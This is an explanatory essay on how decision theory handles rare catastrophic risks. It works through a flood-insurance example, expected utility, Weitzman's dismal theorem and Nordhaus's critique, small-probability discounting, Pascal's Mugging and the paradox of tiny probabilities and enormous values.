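# Decisions about low-probability catastrophic risks: what is rational, what people do and what helps

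## Why rare catastrophes are hard to decide about, and three kinds of theory

A low-probability catastrophic risk is a small chance of a very large loss that is hard or impossible to reverse. Floods and reactor accidents are familiar examples, and severe failures of AI systems are a newer one. Such risks are difficult both for decision theory, the study of how agents do and should choose, and for the people who face them. The difficulty arises even in ordinary decisions, such as whether to buy home insurance.

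*High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) describes a homeowner on the banks of the Brown River who is deciding whether to buy flood insurance. The river is not particularly known for flooding, so the owner is not very worried, but a severe flood could badly damage or destroy the house. The paper calls choices like this high-stakes decisions. They are distinctive because the possible financial or emotional loss is large and reversing the decision later is expensive.

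Going without flood insurance has the second property, irreversibility, only once the building floods and it is too late to buy cover. Until then, the decision is easy to undo, because an owner can take out a policy or cancel an existing one.

### Probability, expected value and utility

Suppose a household on such a river has $200,000 in total wealth, most of it in the house, and faces a 1% chance each year of a flood that would cost it $180,000.

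In the 1960s the US government based its National Flood Insurance Program on the flood that has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year, according to the US Geological Survey explainer *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*. People call this the "100-year flood", which is misleading because the chance is 1% every year, however recently the last one happened. A thousand years of records would contain about ten such floods, some 15 years apart or less and others more than 150. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

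The 1% could be an objective chance, a person's degree of belief, or the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. The mathematics of choice works with any of these interpretations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*.

Expected value is the average payoff, calculated by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding the results. For the household, the expected loss is 0.01 × $180,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $1,800 a year. The household never actually loses $1,800 in a year, because it loses nothing in nearly every year and $180,000, almost everything it has, in a rare one.

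That is one reason to doubt that money is the right thing to average. Daniel Bernoulli gave the classic argument in 1738. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, so its expected value is 10,000 ducats. A rich man does well to buy it and a pauper does not, although the odds and prizes are the same for both. Bernoulli concluded that each further ducat is worth less to a person the more that person already has. This worth to the chooser is called utility, and most decision theorists now treat it as a measure of preference, not pleasure. A flood would leave the household with $20,000 and take some dollars that it badly needs, so a policy costing somewhat more than $1,800 may well be worth buying. Expected utility theory makes this exact by averaging utilities instead of dollars.

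Utilities have to show how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If staying dry with free hands scores 10, staying dry with an umbrella 5 and getting wet 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the scores are 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Likewise, everyone may agree that paying a premium is bad and ruin is worse, but still disagree about whether to buy insurance because they disagree about how much worse ruin is.

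### Normative, descriptive and prescriptive theories

A normative theory describes what the household should pay, and a descriptive theory describes what it will pay. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988), in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, added a third kind, prescriptive theory, to this old distinction and gave each kind its own test.

A normative theory describes how an ideally rational agent should choose. It leaves out anxiety, regret, limited attention and the inability to do difficult calculations, and it usually takes the form of axioms. Under transitivity, a common axiom, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Normative principles are judged by whether they are coherent and together describe an acceptable ideal of rational choice. Evidence that people violate them does not count against them.

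A descriptive theory says how people actually choose, and why. It stands or falls by its fit to observed behaviour.

A prescriptive theory sets out what would help real people choose better, given their limits. It is judged by whether people who use it make better decisions. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, compares prescriptive work to engineering, normative work to philosophy and descriptive work to empirical science. He traces the three-way split to several authors who arrived at it independently in the 1980s.

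Bell and colleagues discuss an experiment that bears on all three kinds of theory. Barbara McNeil and her co-workers asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Under treatment A, 10 people in 100 die during the treatment and 38 are alive after five years. Under treatment B, nobody dies during the treatment, but only 26 are alive after five years. Of those told how many people survive, 37% chose B, compared with 61% of those told how many die. On the usual normative view, the wording should make no difference, since the facts are the same. A descriptive theory has to explain the 24-point difference. The prescriptive problem is how to present the figures to patients. It has no obvious neutral solution, because people who saw both versions together answered much like those who saw only the deaths.

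Good advice may differ from the normative theory because, as Baron argues, calculation takes time and effort. A household that spent a month of weekends finding its ideal policy might lose more through the effort than it gained over a rule of thumb. Some prescriptive proposals also depart from the norm deliberately. *What Common Ground Exists for Descriptive, Prescriptive, and Normative Utility Theories?* (1994) recommends full compliance with the axioms on preference, but lets people start from the status quo and divide a problem into gains and losses, a habit it calls suspect from a normative point of view.

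Writers agree more on the distinction than on the words for it. Bell and colleagues note that some authors use "normative" and "prescriptive" interchangeably, and they claimed their own stricter usage only for their chapter. Kunreuther and colleagues put all three words in their subtitle but then write of decisions "prescribed by normative models". Readers therefore have to work out whether "what theory prescribes" means the ideal or the advice.

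### Why a bias needs a norm

Suppose an insurer offers the household full cover for $2,500 a year, and the household declines. Is that a bias?

The household's decision to decline insurance is right by some standards and wrong by others. By expected value, it is right, because it saves $700 a year on average. By expected utility, it is a mistake if the value of extra money falls even moderately as wealth grows. It is a far worse mistake under a rule that considers only the worst outcome, because any premium below $180,000 is then worth paying. Under a rule that treats a 1% chance as zero, declining is right.

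Baron defines a bias as a systematic deviation from a normative model, as opposed to random error, so calling something a bias presupposes such a model. The University of Pennsylvania's *A table of biases*, a teaching aid for a course on judgment and decision making, lists each bias with the norm it violates. It describes "Overweighting low probabilities" as a violation of expected utility theory, which requires an outcome's weight to be proportional to its probability. Anyone who rejects that requirement can call overweighting a bias only if it violates some other norm.

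Expected utility is the prevailing theory of rational choice, but some people do reject it. The same encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) lists four major challenges to the claim that it covers all rational preferences: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. At least three of these come up directly in decisions about catastrophe, so much of the argument over whether people are irrational about rare disasters is about which standard of rationality to apply.

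Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist, thinks his colleagues find biases too readily. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) defines a bias as a systematic gap between judgment and "a true value or norm", but researchers can use the wrong benchmark even where a true value exists. In a well-known study from 1978, 39 college students estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They seemed to overestimate the rare causes and underestimate the common ones. But the researchers had compared the estimates with a line on which every guess equals the true figure. Guesses that contain random error follow a flatter line even if nobody tends to guess too high or too low, an effect statisticians call regression toward the mean. In data from a 2005 repetition with 45 participants, predicting the true figures from the guesses, instead of the other way round, made people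 appear to *under*estimate the rare causes. The flattened curve, which writers have often cited as proof of bias, therefore cannot settle whether people are biased about rare dangers.

A wrong norm is one way to explain a gap between theory and behaviour without calling anyone irrational. Stanovich and West (2001), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, list three more: a momentary slip, a limit on what the mind can compute, and a different understanding of the task. The household might have forgotten the renewal date. It might be unable to do the sums. Or it might expect the government to pay for part of the rebuilding, in which case it was deciding about a smaller loss than the $180,000 the analyst assumed.

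Baron insists that a norm still needs a justification independent of what people do, usually a philosophical or mathematical one. If theorists assume that people are rational and derive their standards from observed behaviour, they will find that people are rational and need no help. Polonioli takes a middle position in *Blame it on the Norm* that seems about right. Some alleged biases do reflect standards that are too narrow, but Polonioli doubts that the traditional standards should be abandoned, or that replacing them would make people look much more rational.

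### What rare disasters do to each kind of theory

Lack of feedback is the most obvious difficulty. An uninsured household with a 1% yearly risk of flooding has a 74% chance of seeing no flood in 30 years. At twice that risk, it would still have a 55% chance. Three dry decades are therefore very weak evidence of which risk the household faces, though they will feel like much stronger evidence. Kunreuther and colleagues call the feedback on such decisions "sparse and censored". For instance, an owner who raises the house on stilts may never learn what would have happened without them.

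Researchers lack the same evidence. They cannot impose a $180,000 loss on a laboratory volunteer, and Kunreuther and colleagues concede that their field knows far more about how people choose a brand of coffee than about how they make critical choices. Evidence about which advice works is even scarcer. Bell and colleagues, who favoured expected utility as a practical tool, admitted that they could cite no trial in which decision makers randomly assigned to learn the method did better than the rest. A small trial of this kind would reveal almost nothing about rare disasters. Fifty households that each face a 1% yearly risk of flooding can expect one flood among them every two years, so good and bad advice would look alike for a very long time.

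The probabilities are also poorly known. *The Dark Art of Estimating Flood Risks* (2017), a post on the environmental-law blog Legal Planet, cites a National Research Council example in which the best estimate of the 100-year flood at one site was 4,310 cubic feet per second, with 90% confidence limits of 3,008 and 6,176. If a house there floods at 4,310, its yearly chance of flooding may be 1%, or well above or below that. On the Big Piney River in Missouri, the USGS gives a 90% range for the height of the 100-year flood that spans two and a quarter feet, enough to make the difference between a dry ground floor and a flooded one. Feaster (2010), in *Importance of record length with respect to estimating the 1-percent chance flood*, found that the estimate for the Broad River in Georgia also changes with the length of the record and the weather during it.

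For the household, a true flood probability of 0.5% would mean an expected loss of $900, and one of 2% would mean $3,600. A normative theory that takes a single probability as its input gives an answer in either case, but that answer is no more reliable than the probability. Floods are a relatively easy case because people have measured river levels. Kunreuther and colleagues point out that for many catastrophes, nobody has a complete list of the possible consequences, let alone their probabilities.

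The decision may also come only once. A popular defence of expected utility is that over many independent gambles, the average result is very likely to be close to the expected one. An insurer with 100,000 such households on unrelated rivers can rely on this, because its yearly claims would come to between about $1,690 and $1,910 per house in roughly 19 years out of 20. Houses on a single river flood together, so a purely local insurer could not do the same. Nor can the household, which will probably lose nothing over 30 years but will lose nearly everything if a flood does come.

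*Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* (Schwarz, 2018) extends the long-run argument from identical gambles to a lifetime of different decisions, under certain conditions. One is that the stakes in a single decision must not vastly exceed those in all the others, since otherwise the total would depend almost entirely on that one result. Schwarz finds this condition not too unrealistic, and it probably holds for most of life, but it fails when a decision involves a possible catastrophe.

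The same essay describes a gambler who starts with £1, values each pound equally, and may stake everything on each toss of a fair coin, getting back three times the stake on heads and nothing on tails. Every bet has a positive expected gain, so under the theory the gambler should accept each one. After ten tosses, the gambler's expected holding is about £58, but the chance of having any money left is 1 in 1,024. A loss that cannot be reversed also ends the series of bets over which gains and losses were supposed to average out.

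So the long-run argument gives the household little reason to maximise expected utility when it decides about the flood. But defenders of the theory also argue that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms will choose as if maximising expected utility, even when the choice is made only once. The dispute is then about whether people who face ruin are rational only if their preferences satisfy those axioms.

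## Expected utility and losses without limit

The best-known axioms for expected utility come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published them in the 1940s. They concern preferences between gambles, where a gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Abram Demski, writing for the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, lists four:

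- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: the rule, already introduced, that preferences must form a consistent order.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a given chance of A, with C otherwise, is better than the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

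Under the independence axiom, a household that prefers insurance policy A to policy B should also prefer a coin toss between A and no policy to a coin toss between B and no policy.

The axioms turn preferences into numbers as follows. Give the household's best outcome, keeping $200,000, a utility of 1, and its worst, being left with $20,000, a utility of 0. By continuity, any sum in between is exactly as good as some gamble between those two. Suppose the household would as soon have $110,000 for certain as a 74% chance of $200,000 and a 26% chance of $20,000. Then $110,000 has a utility of 0.74. Independence lets us replace every outcome in a complicated gamble with its equivalent mixture of best and worst, until only a single overall chance of the best outcome remains. That chance is the gamble's expected utility, and the household should choose the gamble for which it is highest. In general,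 for an act A that leads to outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

EU(A) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The numbers only represent the agent's preferences, as *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* explains, so nobody has to do these sums in their head.

The household in the example is risk averse. Its gamble pays about $153,000 on average, yet it would accept $110,000 instead. In expected utility theory, this risk aversion comes entirely from the diminishing value of extra money.

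### What the household should pay

Logarithmic utility, which Bernoulli himself proposed, is a simple function with this property. Under it, a 10% rise in wealth is worth the same to a rich household as to a poor one. Without insurance, the household's expected utility is 0.99 × ln 200,000 + 0.01 × ln 20,000. With full cover at a premium P, its utility is ln(200,000 − P) whether or not the river floods. The most it should pay is the premium that makes the two equal. Since $20,000 is a tenth of $200,000, this gives

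P = 200,000 × (1 − 10^−0.01) ≈ $4,550.

Paying two and a half times the expected loss of $1,800 can be rational, so the $2,500 policy that the household declined earlier would have been a good buy. An insurer that spreads its risks over many rivers could also profit at that price, so insurance can benefit both sides even though the buyer loses money on average.

The answer depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth rises. Economists often use the utility functions u(c) = c^(1−α)/(1−α), where c is wealth or consumption and α is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. A higher α means stronger risk aversion, and α = 0 means none. The formula is undefined at α = 1, so logarithmic utility is used there. The table gives the most the household should pay for full cover, first for the flood it faces and then for a slightly worse one that would leave it with one dollar.

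| Risk aversion α | Flood leaves $20,000 | Flood leaves $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,800 | $2,000 |
| 1 | $4,550 | $23,000 |
| 2 | $16,500 | $199,900 |
| 3 | $58,200 | $199,990 |

The second flood does only 11% more damage in dollars, but at α = 2 it multiplies the acceptable premium by twelve. For α of 1 or more, utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so the household should pay any amount less than its total wealth to avoid a flood that would leave it with nothing, whether the chance of that flood is 1% or one in a trillion.

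Few people would accept that advice. A family with no savings still has earnings and relatives, so zero wealth is not infinitely bad for it. An infinitely bad outcome also violates the continuity axiom, because a gamble with any chance of it is worse than every ordinary outcome. The functions in the table work well over the range of wealth that most decisions involve, but they become unreliable near zero, where catastrophes leave people.

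### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked what expected utility theory recommends when the losses from a disaster have no clear upper limit and nobody knows its probability well. His example was global warming, but the mathematics is general. He called his result the "dismal theorem".

Weitzman's model has two dates, today and about two centuries from now. Consumption, net of all climate damage, is 1 today and C in the future. He works with Y = ln C, so Y = 0 means no change and Y = −4.6 means a fall to 1% of today's level. The utility function comes from the family in the table. He measures the danger by how much consumption people should give up today to secure one more unit in the future. That amount is proportional to expected marginal utility, the average of C^−α, which is large if future consumption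 may be very low.

Suppose Y follows a normal distribution with known mean μ and standard deviation s. Expected marginal utility is then exp(−αμ + ½α²s²). With α = 2, the factor that depends on s is 1.08 when s is 0.2, 7.4 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2 and 66 million when s is 3. It rises steeply but is always finite. Economists routinely use formulas like this one.

In practice, nobody knows s, so people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, n, and their prior beliefs. Weitzman represents those beliefs by a density proportional to s^−k, where a higher k means more confidence that s is small. Even after the observations are taken into account, the density at very large values of s shrinks only as a power of s, roughly s^−(n+k).

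Uncertainty about the standard deviation, s, makes extreme outcomes more likely. A forecaster who knows that s is 2 gives an outcome 6 or more below the mean a probability of 0.13%. One who thinks that s is equally likely to be 1 or 3 gives it 1.1%, more than eight times as much, almost all of it from the possibility that s is 3. With only two possible values of s, the tails are still thin. But when s can be arbitrarily large and its density shrinks only as a power of s, averaging over s turns the normal distribution into Student's t, whose tails also shrink only as a power. Near the mean, the two distributions look almost the same.

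Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shows how far such curves can diverge. He fits a normal distribution and a Pareto distribution, the standard example of a fat-tailed distribution, to the same central estimates of the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

| Eventual warming of at least | Pareto (fat tail) | Normal (thin tail) |
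|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

He describes the exercise as little more than conjecture, but it shows that people who agree about everything up to 4.5°C can disagree by a factor of 20,000 about 10°C.

The last step combines the fat tail with the utility function. Expected marginal utility for a given s grows as exp(½α²s²), while the density of s shrinks only as a power of s. The exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average of expected marginal utility over all values of s is infinite. If α is above 1, expected utility itself is minus infinity. Weitzman extends the result for marginal utility well beyond the normal distribution and to any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive level.

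More data do not remove the infinity, because n + k remains finite, but they change which outcomes produce it. Take α = 2 and an estimated standard deviation of 0.5. If n + k is 10, probability times marginal utility shrinks as outcomes get worse until consumption is about 1% of today's level, and then starts to grow. If n + k is 100, it does not start to grow until consumption is below 10⁻²⁰ of today's level, which has no economic meaning. The theorem applies equally to both cases, but the growth begins at a conceivable disaster only when data are scarce.

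Weitzman drew a similar distinction between climate change and asteroids. Astronomers know a lot about orbits and past collisions, so n + k is high. He thought it was much lower for a rapid and unprecedented rise in greenhouse gases. He estimated a 1% chance of warming above 20°C, though he called the estimate crude.

### How fat is too fat?

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows that the argument depends on two exponents. He keeps the same utility function, c^(1−α)/(1−α) with α above 1, and assumes that the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to c^k, where a low k means a fat tail. Density times utility is then proportional to −c^(k+1−α). Expected utility is the integral of density times utility over all levels of consumption down to zero, and it is finite only if k + 2 is greater than α.

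With k = 1, the condition holds for α = 2, since 3 is greater than 2, but fails for α = 3.5. We can see the difference by supposing that consumption lies between 0 and 1 with density 2c and adding up expected utility only above some cutoff.

| Cutoff | Chance of a worse outcome | Total, α = 2 | Total, α = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 10 thousand | −1.98 | −14.4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 million | −1.9998 | −158 |
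| 0.000001 | 1 in a trillion | −1.999998 | −1,598 |
| None | – | −2 | minus infinity |

At α = 2, outcomes with a chance below one in 10,000 hardly affect the total. At α = 3.5, each further step into the tail adds outcomes that are 10,000 times less likely than the ones before, yet makes the total about ten times worse. A fat tail therefore produces an infinite loss only if it is fat enough relative to the degree of risk aversion.

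The condition for marginal utility is stricter: k + 1 must be greater than α. Even the case of α = 2 and k = 1 fails it, so the value of one more sure unit of consumption is infinite although expected utility is −2. (The 2010 draft gives α = 2.5 and k = 1.5 as a case in which both are finite. By its own condition, expected marginal utility is infinite there too.)

In this version, consumption has a density of c^k, so the density of its logarithm shrinks exponentially, whereas in the dismal theorem it shrinks only as a power. Expected utility can therefore stay finite here for a moderate α, while in Weitzman's model it is infinite for any α above 1. Nordhaus notes this difference and counts the choice of variable as another important assumption behind the theorem.

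Nordhaus sorts decisions into three classes according to how much the tail affects them. Suppose officials are deciding how close to a fault line people may build. Planning for the 100-year earthquake leads them to a limit of 100 metres, and they then repeat the analysis for the 1,000-year earthquake, the 10,000-year earthquake and so on. If the limit hardly changes, the decision shows tail irrelevance. If it changes a lot but eventually settles, the decision shows weak tail dominance, which means that rare earthquakes matter but the officials can still find a best limit. If it goes to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and never settles, no best limit exists. This is strong tail dominance, the case that the dismal theorem describes.

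### Asteroids, policies and upper limits

Nordhaus doubts that real problems belong in that class. In one of his objections, he imagines an asteroid that might destroy humanity and that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption has a utility of minus infinity, we should spend the money however small the chance of a collision, even 10^−1,000,000. Societies do not behave like this, and it is hard to believe that they should. He suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, much as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

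He also points out that the theorem doesn't include policies. It evaluates one uncertain future, whereas a decision compares at least two. The worst asteroids, for example, would make the future look terrible, but if no available policy could stop them, they wouldn't affect what anyone should do. Even when policies do affect the tail, there can still be a best policy if one of them has an infinite expected loss.

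Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviews this objection and proves a version of it. If people can transfer consumption to the future with certainty, an infinite value for the first unit means only that they should transfer more than nothing. Any guaranteed amount sets a minimum level of future consumption, which makes the expected values finite. For α = 2 and k = 1, with the table's density and equal weight on both dates, the best transfer is about 23% of today's consumption.

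Millner does not think this is enough to dismiss the theorem, because nobody can safely transfer consumption through a climate catastrophe. A more realistic policy makes the tail thinner without removing it. He assumes that the density of extreme warming T shrinks as T^−g, where g may rise with spending on emission cuts, and that consumption falls as T^−γ. Expected utility is then finite only if g is greater than 1 + γ(α − 1). If every policy meets this condition, an ordinary best policy exists. If only strong policies meet it, the theorem is useful because it rules out every policy that leaves the tail too fat. If none do, expected utility cannot rank the policies. With g = 2 and γ = 2, a value of γ that Millner takes from Nordhaus's climate model, the condition fails once α reaches 1.5, which many economists would consider a modest degree of risk aversion.

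The remaining objections are about evidence. Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods he looked at, and by more than half in 1.1%. He estimated that the chance of output falling below a fraction c of its peak shrinks, as c gets smaller, roughly in proportion to c^4.2 across all the disasters and c^2.4 across the very worst. Expected utility would then be finite unless α were above about 5.2, or 3.4 using only the very worst disasters, and Weitzman himself considers an α of 2 plausible.

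This evidence is weaker than it looks. For marginal utility, the thresholds are 4.2 and 2.4. The draft's figures are each one higher because it mistakenly uses the exponent for the cumulative probability as the exponent for the density. The lower threshold has a standard error of 0.75, so it does not clearly exclude a dismal result even at α = 2. The disasters were also national, mostly wars and collapses in commodity prices, and other countries could still send aid, so they are little guide to a disaster that strikes every country at once.

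Nordhaus also argues for an upper limit on warming. In a 400,000-year ice-core record from Vostok in Antarctica, temperature and carbon dioxide rise and fall together. This is partly because warming releases carbon dioxide, so the record should overstate how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet. He concludes that a doubling of carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12°C of warming, and that this limit rules out strong tail dominance.

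But harm can be unlimited even if warming is limited. Millner objects that the standard damage formulas leave some consumption at any finite temperature, even one that would boil blood. If consumption instead reaches zero at some temperature below the limit, any positive chance of reaching that temperature makes the expected loss infinite again for α of 1 or more. The same applies to the household if the river can never rise more than four metres but a rise of three metres would leave it with nothing.

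### What is left without the infinity

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered an earlier version of these objections. He agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount, and that it is easy to change the model so that it no longer implies they should. In the 2011 article, he calls infinity a "side show" and says the real problem is that the advice is not robust, because it depends heavily on assumptions about the tail that nobody can check.

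Weitzman's original paper already limited the loss by setting a minimum level of consumption. It derives that level from a number, λ, that measures how much people would pay to reduce the risk of death. If λ is 100, a person needs 1% more consumption to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Weitzman considers 100 roughly right for an individual life and supposes that the figure for civilisation would be much higher. Strictly speaking, the dismal theorem says that expected marginal utility rises without limit as λ grows, whatever the values of n and k.

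If α = 2, society should give up a share qλ/(1 + qλ) of its consumption to remove a probability q of this worst outcome. In Weitzman's example, q is 0.5% and λ is 1,000, so the share is 83%. It falls to 33% if λ is 100 and rises to 98% if λ is 10,000. He thinks λ can be known to within a factor of ten at best. So even when the loss is finite and the probability is agreed, uncertainty about λ leaves open whether society should give up a third of its consumption or five-sixths.

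The limit answers the asteroid objection. If λ is 1,000 and the chance of a collision is 10⁻²⁰, the recommended spending is about 10⁻¹⁷ of world consumption, which is less than a cent. The advice remains fragile for the probabilities people argue about, which are small but not negligible compared with 1/λ.

Millner is more optimistic about limiting the loss. He proposes a utility function that behaves like the usual ones at ordinary levels of consumption but stays finite at zero. In his example, raising one parameter from 0.001 to 1 changes the value of a sure future unit by a factor of about 100 million, but further increases make little difference. He also cites Graciela Chichilnisky's theorem that when utility has limits, changing the outcomes of sufficiently improbable events doesn't reverse a strict preference between two options. He concludes that with a limit, even a very low one,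 the choice of policy doesn't depend on the tail.

That conclusion seems too strong. The theorem guarantees that some probability is small enough to ignore, but how small depends on the limit and on how close the two options are. In the 83% example the loss has a limit, yet a probability of 0.5% still almost entirely determines the result. A reasonable limit can make the calculation usable, but someone has to justify that particular limit.

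Total welfare can fall without limit even when each person's loss of utility is limited. Millner constructs a population in which every individual's utility is finite at zero consumption, yet total welfare falls to minus infinity while consumption is still positive, because of a tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people. He assumes no upper limit on how risk averse a person can be, so the example is more a warning about adding up preferences than a description of any real society.

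*Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (Frank, 2017) reports estimates by the economist Simon Dietz that show the effect of a limit in practice. Dietz estimated the damage done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, allowing for catastrophes but capping the loss at 99% of consumption. If emissions continued unchecked, the average was $445 a tonne under one set of assumptions about discounting and risk aversion, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $21 to $1,862, and $346 under another. The US government had used the same climate model to arrive at about $43, but with a higher discount rate, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Allowing for catastrophe raised the estimate a great deal, but the choice of discount rate still mattered. Frank adds that any cap based on the value of civilisation raises ethical problems of its own, such as whether a civilisation is worth more than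 the sum of the lives in it.

Weitzman also argues that people who are unsure whether the tail is fat or thin should lean towards the fat-tailed view rather than settle halfway. Suppose two equally credible advisers disagree, one saying that a house like yours almost never burns down and the other that you need full fire insurance. You should lean towards buying the insurance rather than toss a coin. Similarly, someone who gives equal credence to the fat-tailed and thin-tailed curves for warming should put the chance of 10°C at 0.7%, which is half the fat-tailed figure but 10,000 times the thin-tailed one. The fat tail will dominate the average as long as it has a serious chance of being right.

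This argument supports more caution but does not establish how much, and it also applies to the remedies. Weitzman asks how the bad tail of climate change compares with those of nuclear power and of deliberately engineering the climate, and says he does not know. He names several other possible catastrophes, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems", and suggests that each may need its own assessment. If both acting and not acting had an infinite expected loss, we could not use the theory to choose between them. Putting finite limits on losses makes the comparison possible, but the result then depends on those limits.

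The household's flood raises none of these difficulties because it can cost at most $180,000. Once the household has settled on a probability and a degree of risk aversion, the answer follows. For a risk with no such limit, it is sensible to include rarer and rarer outcomes, as in Nordhaus's earthquake example, and check whether the best decision stops changing. Analysts often skip this check and treat every outcome beyond some cutoff as impossible. Weitzman objects that a small and imprecise probability is still not zero, so ignoring it requires a separate argument.

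## Whether very small probabilities may be ignored

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in a letter of 1714 that people should ignore very small probabilities, an idea philosophers now call small-probability discounting, or Nicolausian discounting. He was responding to a puzzle now known as the St Petersburg game. The player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8), so the total is infinite, yet it seems absurd to pay a fortune to play. Nicolaus's answer was that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls" (quoted in Kosonen 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*). His cousin Daniel answered instead that each extra dollar is worth less to someone the richer they are, but expected utility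 is still infinite if the prizes grow fast enough, unless utility has an upper limit.

Ignoring small probabilities requires a threshold. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. At that threshold, only the first 13 tosses of the St. Petersburg game count, and the game is worth about $13. The philosopher Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton sets his own threshold near one in a quadrillion, roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row, and thinks each person may choose their own. The highest and lowest of these thresholds differ by a factor of more than 100 billion. The household's 1% flood risk is above all of them, so none of them supports treating it as zero.

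Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Besides the St Petersburg game, he relies on Pascal's Mugging, a story that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009. A stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises him a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return. If Pascal thinks there is even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the stranger will keep the promise, his expected gain is 1,000 happy days. If he still refuses, the stranger can promise more. Promising more does not help if each tenfold increase makes the promise more than ten times less likely to be kept, but expected utility theory does not require the probability to fall that fast. A threat would work as well as a promise. The story is a finite version of Pascal's wager, in which any chance of an infinite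 reward in heaven outweighs every earthly cost.

Someone who accepts long-shot offers will almost certainly lose money and gain nothing. Monton adds that people live only once, and too briefly for such gambles to pay off on average. The long-run argument for expected utility relies on that averaging, so it becomes a reason to doubt the theory.

### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that refusing such gambles also has drawbacks. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering further trades, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

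| Trades made | Years | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Each trade looks favorable, yet after 50,000 of them you will almost certainly die that night. The paradox is that three premises cannot all be true: each ticket is better than the one before, betterness is transitive, and the last ticket is not better than the first.

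A theory of how to rank gambles is timid if it rejects the first premise. At some point it won't rank a slightly less likely payoff higher, however much larger that payoff is. A theory that rejects the last premise is reckless, meaning that for any sure good and any probability above zero, it ranks a gamble on some large enough finite prize above the sure good. The remaining option is to deny transitivity. The argument doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because a finite series of small steps leads from certainty to any positive probability. Every theory is therefore timid, reckless or non-transitive.

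The table also applies to catastrophes if its years are years of suffering. Each ticket then seems worse than the one before, because it carries ten times the suffering at almost the same probability. If each ticket is in fact worse, and "worse than" is transitive, you should accept a year of suffering for certain to avoid a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of suffering for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years.

The labels are confusing here because recklessness about losses means extreme caution. A reckless society would accept any sure loss to remove any chance, however small, of a large enough disaster, as in Nordhaus's asteroid example. Timidity about losses means tolerating enormous disasters. Suppose an agency is choosing between two dam designs, and the second is 0.1% less likely to fail but would kill more people if it did. For some death toll and some probability of failure, a timid agency would not prefer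 the first design, however many more people the second would kill.

### What each answer costs

Under expected utility theory, being timid about losses is the same as setting a limit on how bad a loss can be. The objections to timidity therefore also apply to the limits that Weitzman and Millner proposed.

One objection to bounded theories is that they favour strange gambles. Suppose that 10¹⁰ years of misery is already close to the lower limit of utility. One gamble gives an even chance of that or one hour of happiness. A second gives an even chance of 10⁸⁰ years of misery or an hour and one second of happiness. The extra misery hardly changes the utility, so the extra second of happiness can make the second gamble better. Beckstead and Thomas give the mirror image, with years of happiness and an extra second of misery. They find risk-seeking about very bad outcomes especially hard to accept.

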